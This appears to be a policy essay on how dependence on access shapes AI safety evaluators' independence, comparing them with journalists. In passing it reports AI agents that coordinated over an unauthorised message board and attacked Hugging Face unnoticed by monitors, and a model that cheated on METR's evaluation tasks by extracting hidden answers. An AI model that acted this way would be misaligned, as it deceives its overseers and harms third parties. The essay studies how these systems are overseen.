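They don't give an example of a judgment call, though. It could have been agreeing to paraphrase a quotation after one objection instead of arguing for another week, which would have mattered little to readers. Or it could have been moving a criticism of OpenAI from the first page to the fortieth, which could have affected what many people took from the report, even if every claim stayed in it.

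The footnote therefore comes close to meeting the definition of self-censorship used for reporters, but it lacks a necessary part. The researchers identify what they could lose and say that this risk affected them, but nobody outside knows what criticism they softened or omitted, or whether the judgment calls involved criticism at all. The footnote is also poor evidence of access-driven capture, since the researchers noticed the pressure and told their readers about it.

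These evaluators also worry about other people's access, which the usual account of an outsider protecting a private benefit leaves out. In the earlier calculation, a story had to be worth more than 27 to justify risking access worth 10 a year. Suppose a harsh report might also lead labs to exclude two other evaluators whose access is worth just as much. The threshold stays at 27 for an evaluator who cares only about its own access, but rises to 81 for one who cares equally about all three. A public-spirited evaluator could therefore be more cautious than a selfish one. But it should also place a higher value on informing the public now, so its good intentions don't determine whether it will be more or less cautious.

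The argument for this caution is reasonable. If a slightly gentler report persuades five companies to open their records after the next accident, the public may learn more overall. But the same argument will apply to every later report, so an evaluator could keep postponing its most serious criticism for the sake of future investigations that it would also report gently.

### Should METR have accepted these terms?

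Some readers argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could cut text, withhold credits and decline to invite the same people again. They thought OpenAI had gained a reputation for accepting outside scrutiny without accepting much of it. One suggested that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that important records were out of scope.

A public withdrawal would have embarrassed OpenAI, and an evaluator that will accept any terms has little bargaining power. But withdrawing after the first visit would have meant losing the later visits, when OpenAI supplied most of the transcripts. The public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account and what Hugging Face could see. Another reader made roughly this point, calling the investigation too limited but much better than having only the company's version.

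Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, criticised the investigation's scope even though Redwood's chief scientist had co-written the report. He told the newspaper that the investigation had covered "only a small part" of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. His criticism is some evidence against a general silence among insiders.

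Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, questioned whether intellectual property justified the restrictions. She pointed out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that inspection is impossible, but it doesn't show that every redaction in this report was unnecessary.

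OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. The repeat visits support its claim to have cooperated, but the criticism of the scope remains unanswered because OpenAI never extended the investigation to the excluded events.

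### The findings OpenAI let them publish

The report was still blunt. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Fortune compares it with the report OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the alarming messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. METR and Redwood gave more detail about how the agents communicated, counting about 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that had joined the attack.

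The blogger Zvi had found OpenAI's report disappointing and lacking in self-reflection. His reaction to METR and Redwood's report is clear from his title, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Even if OpenAI's feedback softened that report, it still didn't reassure him.

OpenAI's own report is a low standard for comparison, however, because companies rarely write the harshest account of their own failures. The alarming findings were also about the agents, and a report can be frank about an AI system while barely covering its developer's management. Wijk and colleagues could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it handled the incident. Zvi had wanted more about OpenAI's decisions and safety culture, which METR's terms prevented it from providing.

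METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June also produced unwelcome findings. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup.

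The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. An evaluator anxious to please OpenAI could have presented the standard method's result of 11.3 hours with an ordinary warning about uncertainty. Instead, METR published the other estimates and the record cheating rate, and OpenAI approved the text. This shows that OpenAI let METR publish some unfavourable findings, but not whether METR had considered including others.

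METR's overall judgment was more favourable. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, citing the company's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments. The next month, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers while their agents were attacking Hugging Face, and Forlini reports that the company learned about the breach a week later.

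Limited information explains METR's optimism at least as well as leniency does. METR had praised monitoring of internal deployments, whereas these agents were taking part in a test. It had also warned that a pre-release evaluation couldn't establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to OpenAI's systems. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to compare METR's judgments of many labs with what later went wrong at each.

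When METR and Redwood got deeper access, they published more unfavourable findings. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers an exercise that began in July, in which the two organisations found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI had allowed this access, and the Hugging Face investigation, within weeks of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. At least in this case, METR kept its access after publishing a record cheating rate. OpenAI might have reacted differently to a more damaging finding.

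### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, faced a different issue with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI funded the work and had access to the problems, but many people learned this only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, who said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier.

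Besiroglu effectively apologized, saying that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He wrote that the mathematicians who contributed problems "deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that Epoch should have refused any agreement that didn't let it tell them. He didn't claim that the contract left Epoch no choice.

If contributors had known about OpenAI's role sooner, some might have declined to help or asked for different terms. People reading OpenAI's results on the benchmark also needed to know that the company had seen problems its competitors might not have, because training a model on those problems could produce a high score without improving the model's mathematical ability much.

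Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also had a holdout set, a separate group of problems for checking results independently. If a model solved 30 percent of the problems OpenAI had seen but only 10 percent of equally difficult ones in the holdout set, Epoch would have good reason to suspect that OpenAI had trained on the first group. A holdout set is much better protection than a verbal promise because it can reveal that the promise was broken.

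Nothing in Besiroglu's account suggests that Epoch made the problems easier or scored OpenAI's models generously. The restriction on disclosure is well established, but any effect of the funding on Epoch's judgment is only suspected. Epoch also depended on OpenAI mostly for money, which another funder could have provided. The case is similar to METR's because a contract limited what the evaluator could tell people who relied on its work.

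### Which mechanisms were at work?

The evidence is strongest for contract terms, because METR published many of its own and Besiroglu confirmed Epoch's. It is much weaker for changes in evaluators' judgment.

| Evidence | Likely mechanism | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's right to block some METR conclusions | Contract terms | Shown, but no blocked conclusion is known |
| Narrow scope of the Hugging Face investigation | Contract terms | Shown |
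| Redactions and the limit of 30 quotations | Contract terms | Shown, with the effect on readers unknown |
| Edits to emphasis and tone | Lab feedback, possibly bargaining | Admitted, without details |
| Judgment calls in footnote 5 | Self-censorship | Influence admitted, softened criticism only suspected |
| METR's praise for OpenAI's cooperation | Favours and liking | Praise shown, effect on judgment only suspected |
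| OpenAI's choice of investigators | Selection effect | Choice shown, preference for mild critics only suspected |
| Late disclosure of FrontierMath funding | Contract terms | Shown and admitted |

Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff several times and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Gratitude might have made them kinder, but the staff had earned the thanks by answering questions and gathering data during a difficult period. The researchers also used OpenAI's name for the main model, "highly-persistent internal model", which is a mild description of a system whose copies had broken into another company. Borrowed vocabulary is one sign that evaluators have absorbed a lab's framing, but a footnote identifies the term as OpenAI's, which suggests that the researchers were keeping some distance from it.

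It is harder to assess whether OpenAI favours mild critics when it selects evaluators. It chose two organisations that it already knew and that value good relationships with labs, but they were also among the few with the skills for the job. Researchers would need to know whom else OpenAI considered and why it didn't invite them. OpenAI hasn't published this information, and evaluators it turned down may have reason to keep quiet if they hope to be asked next time.

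## What terms have embedded evaluators obtained?

On 12 September 2026, about two weeks after METR and Redwood published their report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive promised outsiders much more access than those investigators had received. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and let outsiders verify that they were being careful. He wanted every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to do so whatever its competitors did.

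Amodei said these embedded evaluators would verify that a company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training process produce the behaviour its developers intend. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims to do.

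Sam Altman replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Reuters reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

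Evaluators inside a lab could overcome a weakness of ordinary testing. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the test's settings. An embedded evaluator could look at what a model did during training and in the company's daily work. But "employee-like access" is vague, and could mean reading internal messages and talking to anyone in the building, or having only a desk, a laptop and a list of approved files.

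### The evaluators' conditions

In September, evaluators published a letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest of these to put in a contract. A lab that dislikes a report can wait for the agreement to expire and invite a different evaluator. A promise not to retaliate therefore offers little protection unless the lab also guarantees access for some time after the report comes out.

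METR made a more specific proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

OpenAI had published its own position in September. It agreed that assessors should control their findings, and said that both sides should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing began, and wanted labs to be able to protect sensitive information. Agreeing on the scope in advance works well when an evaluator has a particular question, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but less well when the evaluator is looking for problems nobody has noticed. At OpenAI in August, for example, the investigators learned how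 the agents had organised themselves only on their last day.

The US government left these questions to the companies. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord contained no rules for how the audits or evaluations should work.

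### Who controls publication?

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the sources said the parties were also discussing whether lab employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once.

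Labs reasonably fear leaks, but the information they most want to protect is often what an evaluator needs to publish. For example, details of how a lab trained a model could help a competitor copy it and also explain why the model cheats. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

A ban on working at two labs would make evaluators somewhat more dependent on each. In the earlier illustration, a substitute worth 8 a year lowered the threshold for publishing from 27 to 5.4. Having to wait a year before using that substitute would raise the threshold to about 7.6. METR has since made agreements with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individual staff, not whole organisations.

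By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more open in its talks with some evaluators, according to one person. Reuters published its first account the following week, too late to have caused the change, although the companies may already have known that journalists were asking questions.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about editorial control was not accurate for all of its discussions with evaluators. It said it had made clear to familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it routinely redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

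Neither reply is a full denial. Anthropic's leaves open that the claim was true of some discussions, and OpenAI's rules out approval of a whole report but not of its most important paragraph. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. But Reuters's account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, who may have had a stake in the outcome.

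### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information, or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, and says it will generally try to share details of a model's architecture when the stakes justify it.

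Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. A disagreement over a passage therefore doesn't hold up the whole report. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

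These are the best terms that any evaluator is publicly known to have obtained from a frontier lab. But Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, which could make that work harder to check. The restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's METR colleagues from noticing if the team becomes too sympathetic to the company.

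Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that employee-level access comes with an employee-level volume of documents. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and therefore to miss things. He notes that a bank gets a larger team of examiners with decades of experience behind it. Regulators also choose a bank's examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

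Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything except redacted passages, and they can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can | Much the same as the second level |

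METR is at the third level and SecureBio is at the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

Giving a new partner sensitive information gradually makes sense, but the prospect of promotion also gives new evaluators a reason to avoid offending the lab. Suppose an evaluator's access is worth 10 a year now, and the evaluator expects a promotion to raise that to 20 from next year. On the earlier assumptions, a critical report would have to be worth more than 54 to justify the risk, compared with 27 if there were no prospect of promotion. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the criteria for promotion and letting someone else decide who meets them.

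### Accenture's Faculty

In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes testing models, trying to make them misbehave, and assessing whether they act as intended. In October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

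Accenture, Faculty's parent company, also has a much larger arrangement with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that each company has committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore strain a partnership worth far more to Accenture than an evaluation, and Faculty's staff would presumably know this without being told. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Faculty has softened or will soften a finding.

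Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators make the choice harder to defend. Clubic reports that evaluators must have no stake in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Faculty meets these requirements depends on whether Anthropic counts the parent company's business. METR has a stronger claim to financial independence, since Tom's Hardware reports that it takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions. But METR has accepted free credits from OpenAI, and its embedded team uses Anthropic's computers and offices. A strict ban on operational dependence would rule out embedding altogether.

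### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before announcing its own embedded evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

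Zvi writes that all three had been closely involved with the resulting report. He says they were ostensibly dismissed for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

If that is what happened, OpenAI may have been enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule. The three employees' connection with outside evaluators doesn't show that the company punished them for being helpful. Zvi worries that the dismissals could still discourage other staff from sharing information with outsiders. An employee who isn't sure what counts as inappropriate may answer only the exact question an evaluator asks. Former Meta employees say that Meta's academic partners got answers this narrow, without anybody losing a job over it.

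Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate that same week with OpenAI for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and wrote that "nobody had a good answer". This is a former employee's account of private talks, but it fits what Reuters had reported about the negotiations in October.

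### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems. Depending on the evaluation, this could include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

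**Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Zvi quotes the four claims they will test:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
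4. If a model did reason about subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess. If the six people work full time, they will have about 500 working days between them. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 working days between them at OpenAI's offices.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It will have access to checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and records from the systems that monitor them. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

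**Transluce**, a research organisation that develops methods for examining AI systems, has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and would learn how test results affect release decisions.

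**Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a lab that may want to buy it.

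The terms OpenAI agreed are closer to what evaluators wanted on publication than on access:

| Condition | Who asked for it | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing access | Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Employee-like access | Amodei's and Altman's pledges | Selected models, data and records, without internal Slack messages |
| Checks on whether the lab keeps its safety commitments | Amodei's pledge | Not the subject of any of the four assessments |
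| Broad access to the lab | Evaluators' letter | A separate scope for each organisation |
| Private interviews with staff | METR's proposal | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, but must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Control of findings | Evaluators' letter | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
| Openness about redactions | METR's proposal | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
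| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators' letter | None reported |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable, but the company can still remove confidential evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion. Readers would then know that Apollo was worried but be unable to judge whether it was right.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it confirms it independently, for instance from the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

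The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But it also gives OpenAI a say over information only its staff know. The rule and the requirement to involve OpenAI when other employees get in touch together make Apollo a poor place to take a complaint. Dana Priest's sources could show her secret buildings without first asking their agency, but an OpenAI employee with similar concerns would have to let the company know before having a substantive conversation.

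### A retreat or a first step?

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to Zvi, all three dismissed researchers thought the structure of the agreements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. They may resent the company, but they know better than most outsiders where its important records are.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack would be similarly useful because people discuss problems there before anyone writes a report about them.

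Zvi agrees that the agreements fall well short of employee-like access. His most serious objection is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei had listed. A model's training run can look fine while managers ignore warnings or skip a test to meet a launch date, and evaluators who examine only the run would probably not find out.

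OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who haven't been pre-approved, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

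Access to training is the strongest argument that the collaborations are a useful first step. The Hugging Face investigation had excluded OpenAI's training, but three months later Apollo could investigate whether training rewards subversion, and METR could study the company's largest run. Zvi considers all four organisations good choices and their investigations valuable. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a beginning.

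Zvi also credits OpenAI with acting voluntarily, while ITPro emphasises political pressure. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, and California sued the company that same week, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". Zvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger promise, and took this as a sign that the company was now measuring itself against the easier commitment.

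OpenAI's plans for 2027 will be a better test. If Transluce gets its longer visit and METR gets a broader scope, the November limits will look like a company's caution in trying something new. If OpenAI offers narrower agreements after critical reports come out, retaliation will be a more plausible explanation, although an evaluator's mistakes or a security breach could also be the cause.

Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that Anthropic has not fully met the promise either. Both labs are doing good things, Zvi says, but neither gives evaluators everything an employee would get. He thinks even a well-meaning company finds this expensive and annoying because it has intellectual property to protect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would make access depend less on a lab's goodwill.

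### Embedded evaluators and embedded reporters

Embedded evaluators, like embedded reporters in Iraq, accept written rules before they enter, work with equipment their host provides, and can look closely at only part of what is happening. METR saw one training run, much as a reporter saw the war from one armoured column. The proposal to have lab employees watch evaluators at work is similar to the military's practice of escorting journalists.

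But embedded evaluators don't rely on their hosts for physical safety, and METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public. Evaluators are also trained to test technical claims, while few reporters could have inspected a battalion's weapons. Apollo has less freedom than the reporters did to publish what insiders say. Embedded reporters used soldiers as sources in nearly all their articles, but Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence before it can publish what an OpenAI employee told it.

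## Which safeguards reduce dependence on access?

In the earlier calculation, an outsider holds back criticism when the source seems likely to retaliate, no substitute is nearly as good, and the outsider expects to need the source for years. Some safeguards weaken one of these conditions. Others leave the dependence in place but help readers see how it affected the work.

### Refusing together

On 3 November 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* told its readers that Disney had barred the newspaper's film critics from advance screenings. Disney objected to the newspaper's reporting on the tax breaks and incentives the company received in Anaheim, the home of Disneyland. It was withholding access from the critics to punish the newspaper for work done by a different part of the newsroom.

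Other critics responded by giving up access they still had. *Disney Ends Blackout of L.A. Times Critics After Public Backlash* (Huddleston, 2017) reports that the *New York Times* and the A.V. Club said their writers would boycott Disney's advance screenings until the ban ended. On 7 November, four critics' associations said they would disqualify Disney's films from their year-end awards until it publicly lifted the ban. Their joint statement, *Response to Disney Blackout of L.A. Times* (National Society of Film Critics, 2017), pointed out that the ban covered any interaction with the newspaper. Disney restored access the same day.

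Disney credited "productive discussions" with the newspaper's new leadership, which may have helped, but the timing suggests that the boycott mattered more. Disney was about to release *Coco* and a *Star Wars* film. According to Flavorwire's *Four Film Critics' Groups Unite to Disqualify Disney From Year-End Awards*, Disney was also promoting five films for awards, and the Los Angeles critics were due to vote on 3 December. In that time, Disney couldn't have found other critics whose prizes meant as much.

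Collective refusal mainly deters retaliation. A source that expects to lose a hundred outsiders if it punishes one will punish fewer. In the earlier illustration, cutting the risk of retaliation from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the threshold for publishing criticism from 27 to 9.

Collective action also raises an ethical problem. Bob Garfield, a host at WNYC Studios, enjoyed Disney's defeat but objected that competing news organisations had acted together and withheld coverage as a weapon. His objection is stronger against the awards vote than against the screening boycott. A critic who skips a screening can still buy a ticket and review the film, whereas the associations threatened to exclude films from awards for reasons unrelated to their quality.

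### When the source can replace them

In September 2025, the Pentagon told reporters they would lose their press badges if they published information that an official had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. After objections, it instead banned "soliciting" unreleased information, although seeking such information is much of a defence reporter's job. On 15 October, nearly the whole press corps, including reporters from Fox News and Newsmax, handed in their badges. CJR's *Yes! You There in the Front, in the Red Hat!* (2025) reports that only two of the Pentagon Press Association's 110 members accepted the rules.

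The Pentagon didn't give way, and announced that month that it had admitted more than 60 new people, many of them from outlets friendly to the administration. One of them, a LindellTV reporter, said that media like hers had not been allowed in the briefing room before, according to the Washington Examiner's *MAGA influencers have jumped in the new Pentagon press pool feet-first*. CJR noted that the Pentagon's rules had mentioned an "expanded press corps" before anybody left, so officials may already have wanted different reporters.

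A boycott relies on the source's dependence on the outlets, which also varies with the substitutes available. Suppose 100 outlets, each worth 1 to a source, all leave. If the source can replace them only with outlets worth 0.2 each, it loses 80. If it values the replacements at 1.1 each, it gains 10.

Nobody seems to have measured how coverage of the Pentagon has changed since reporters lost their desks there. A timeline in CJR lists major stories those reporters have published since. Two days after they left, Reuters revealed that the military was holding two survivors of American strikes on boats. In March 2026, the *Washington Post* found that an Iranian school the United States had bombed was on a military target list by mistake. These stories show that reporters could still expose serious failures, but they don't show how many others the reporters missed.

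The *Post*'s Tara Copp told CJR that she could keep reporting only because earlier access had given her sources, and that a newcomer would find it very difficult. If she is right, the refusal will hurt reporting more as those sources retire or change jobs. Another reporter saw a benefit in having more time for allied embassies, which were now more willing to talk. The Pentagon says leaks have fallen meaningfully under its new policy, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* (2026). Its claim is self-interested and hard to check, but if leaks did fall, the public probably lost some important stories.

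The *New York Times* sued in December 2025. On 20 March 2026, Judge Paul Friedman struck down parts of the policy and ordered the Pentagon to return badges to seven of the newspaper's journalists, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The Pentagon then closed the reporters' workspace and required an escort for every journalist in the building (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*). Friedman ruled against the new rules in April, but an appeals court let the escorts continue while it considered the case. At the hearing on 16 November, one appeals judge said that the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, Law360). More than a year after the exit, the newspaper still had not regained its old access.

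News organizations tried both a boycott and litigation in September 2026, after President Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House. The television networks that share pooled video of the president announced the boycott, according to TPM's *News Organizations Band Together in White House Boycott* (2026). Three days later, a judge temporarily restored the three outlets' passes, so it's hard to tell what the boycott achieved. In October, the judge found that Trump's own comments suggested the president had meant the ban to change the outlets' reporting, according to NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026). By December, the three were back on the grounds but still shut out of the Oval Office and Air Force One, according to IBTimes UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*.

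These rulings don't help an evaluator whom an AI lab drops, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Evaluators could still refuse together. Labs need credible evaluations and couldn't easily replace many evaluators at once, so their position looks more like Disney's. But a lab could turn to a large consulting firm that accepts weaker terms. Evaluators would be in a better position if they all insisted on the same minimum conditions, such as those in their September letter or in AEF-1, a published standard for outside evaluations. An evaluator offered four days with a model could then cite the standard and decline, though it would learn nothing about that model.

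### A legal right to look

Regulation Fair Disclosure reduced the value of private access by making companies disclose material information to everyone at once. A lab can't safely give everyone access to an unreleased model, so legislators have mostly turned to audits. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American measures, and the table adds two European laws.

| Law | Who must admit whom | Who chooses the outsider | Date |
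|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | The law names no authority, which seems to leave the choice to the developer | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to admit anyone | A state agency approves evaluators, and developers decide whether to use one | Approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to admit anyone, but AI auditors must register | The company that wants an audit | Registration by 2029 |
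| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | The largest developers would have an assessment every six months | The Commerce Department would license the assessors | Introduced in July 2026, with no date in force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models must admit the European Commission if it opens an evaluation | The Commission, which can appoint outside experts | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
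| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines must give approved researchers data | Researchers apply, and a national regulator approves them | Non-public data since October 2025 |

Illinois requires an audit of each large lab but doesn't guarantee that an auditor will be rehired. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent", but a lab that dislikes this year's report could presumably hire someone else next year. The law therefore protects outsiders as a group much better than it protects any individual auditor.

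California's laws may help readers recognise a qualified evaluator, but they wouldn't have given SecureBio a fifth day of access to GPT-6 Astra. Connecticut is trying an incentive instead. Its pilot allows up to five approved evaluators, and a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to invite scrutiny, but also to look for a lenient evaluator.

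Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, if it can't get the answers it needs from the developer's documents or if it is investigating a serious risk. Academics and nonprofits get this access only if the Commission appoints them.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving independent researchers their own right to platform data. They must show that they need the data to study risks to the public in the EU and that their request is proportionate. Kalkar and colleagues note that the platform can ask for changes and propose other data, but the regulator decides. A similar rule for AI would let a researcher who doubts Anthropic's claims about Mythos apply to a regulator instead of to Anthropic. Such a rule would still need enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers'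 access to public data.

### Would compulsory access be less candid?

A lab that is legally required to admit an auditor can comply without volunteering any information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data about an algorithm it used, and this impeded later audits. The agency relied on an outside developer for the data, so the failure may reflect inability as much as reluctance. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, gathered extra records for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack and invited them back twice.

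An invitation doesn't guarantee candour either. Meta had chosen to take part, but its researchers reportedly answered precise questions truthfully and volunteered little. Invited outsiders also have more to lose by complaining about poor answers.

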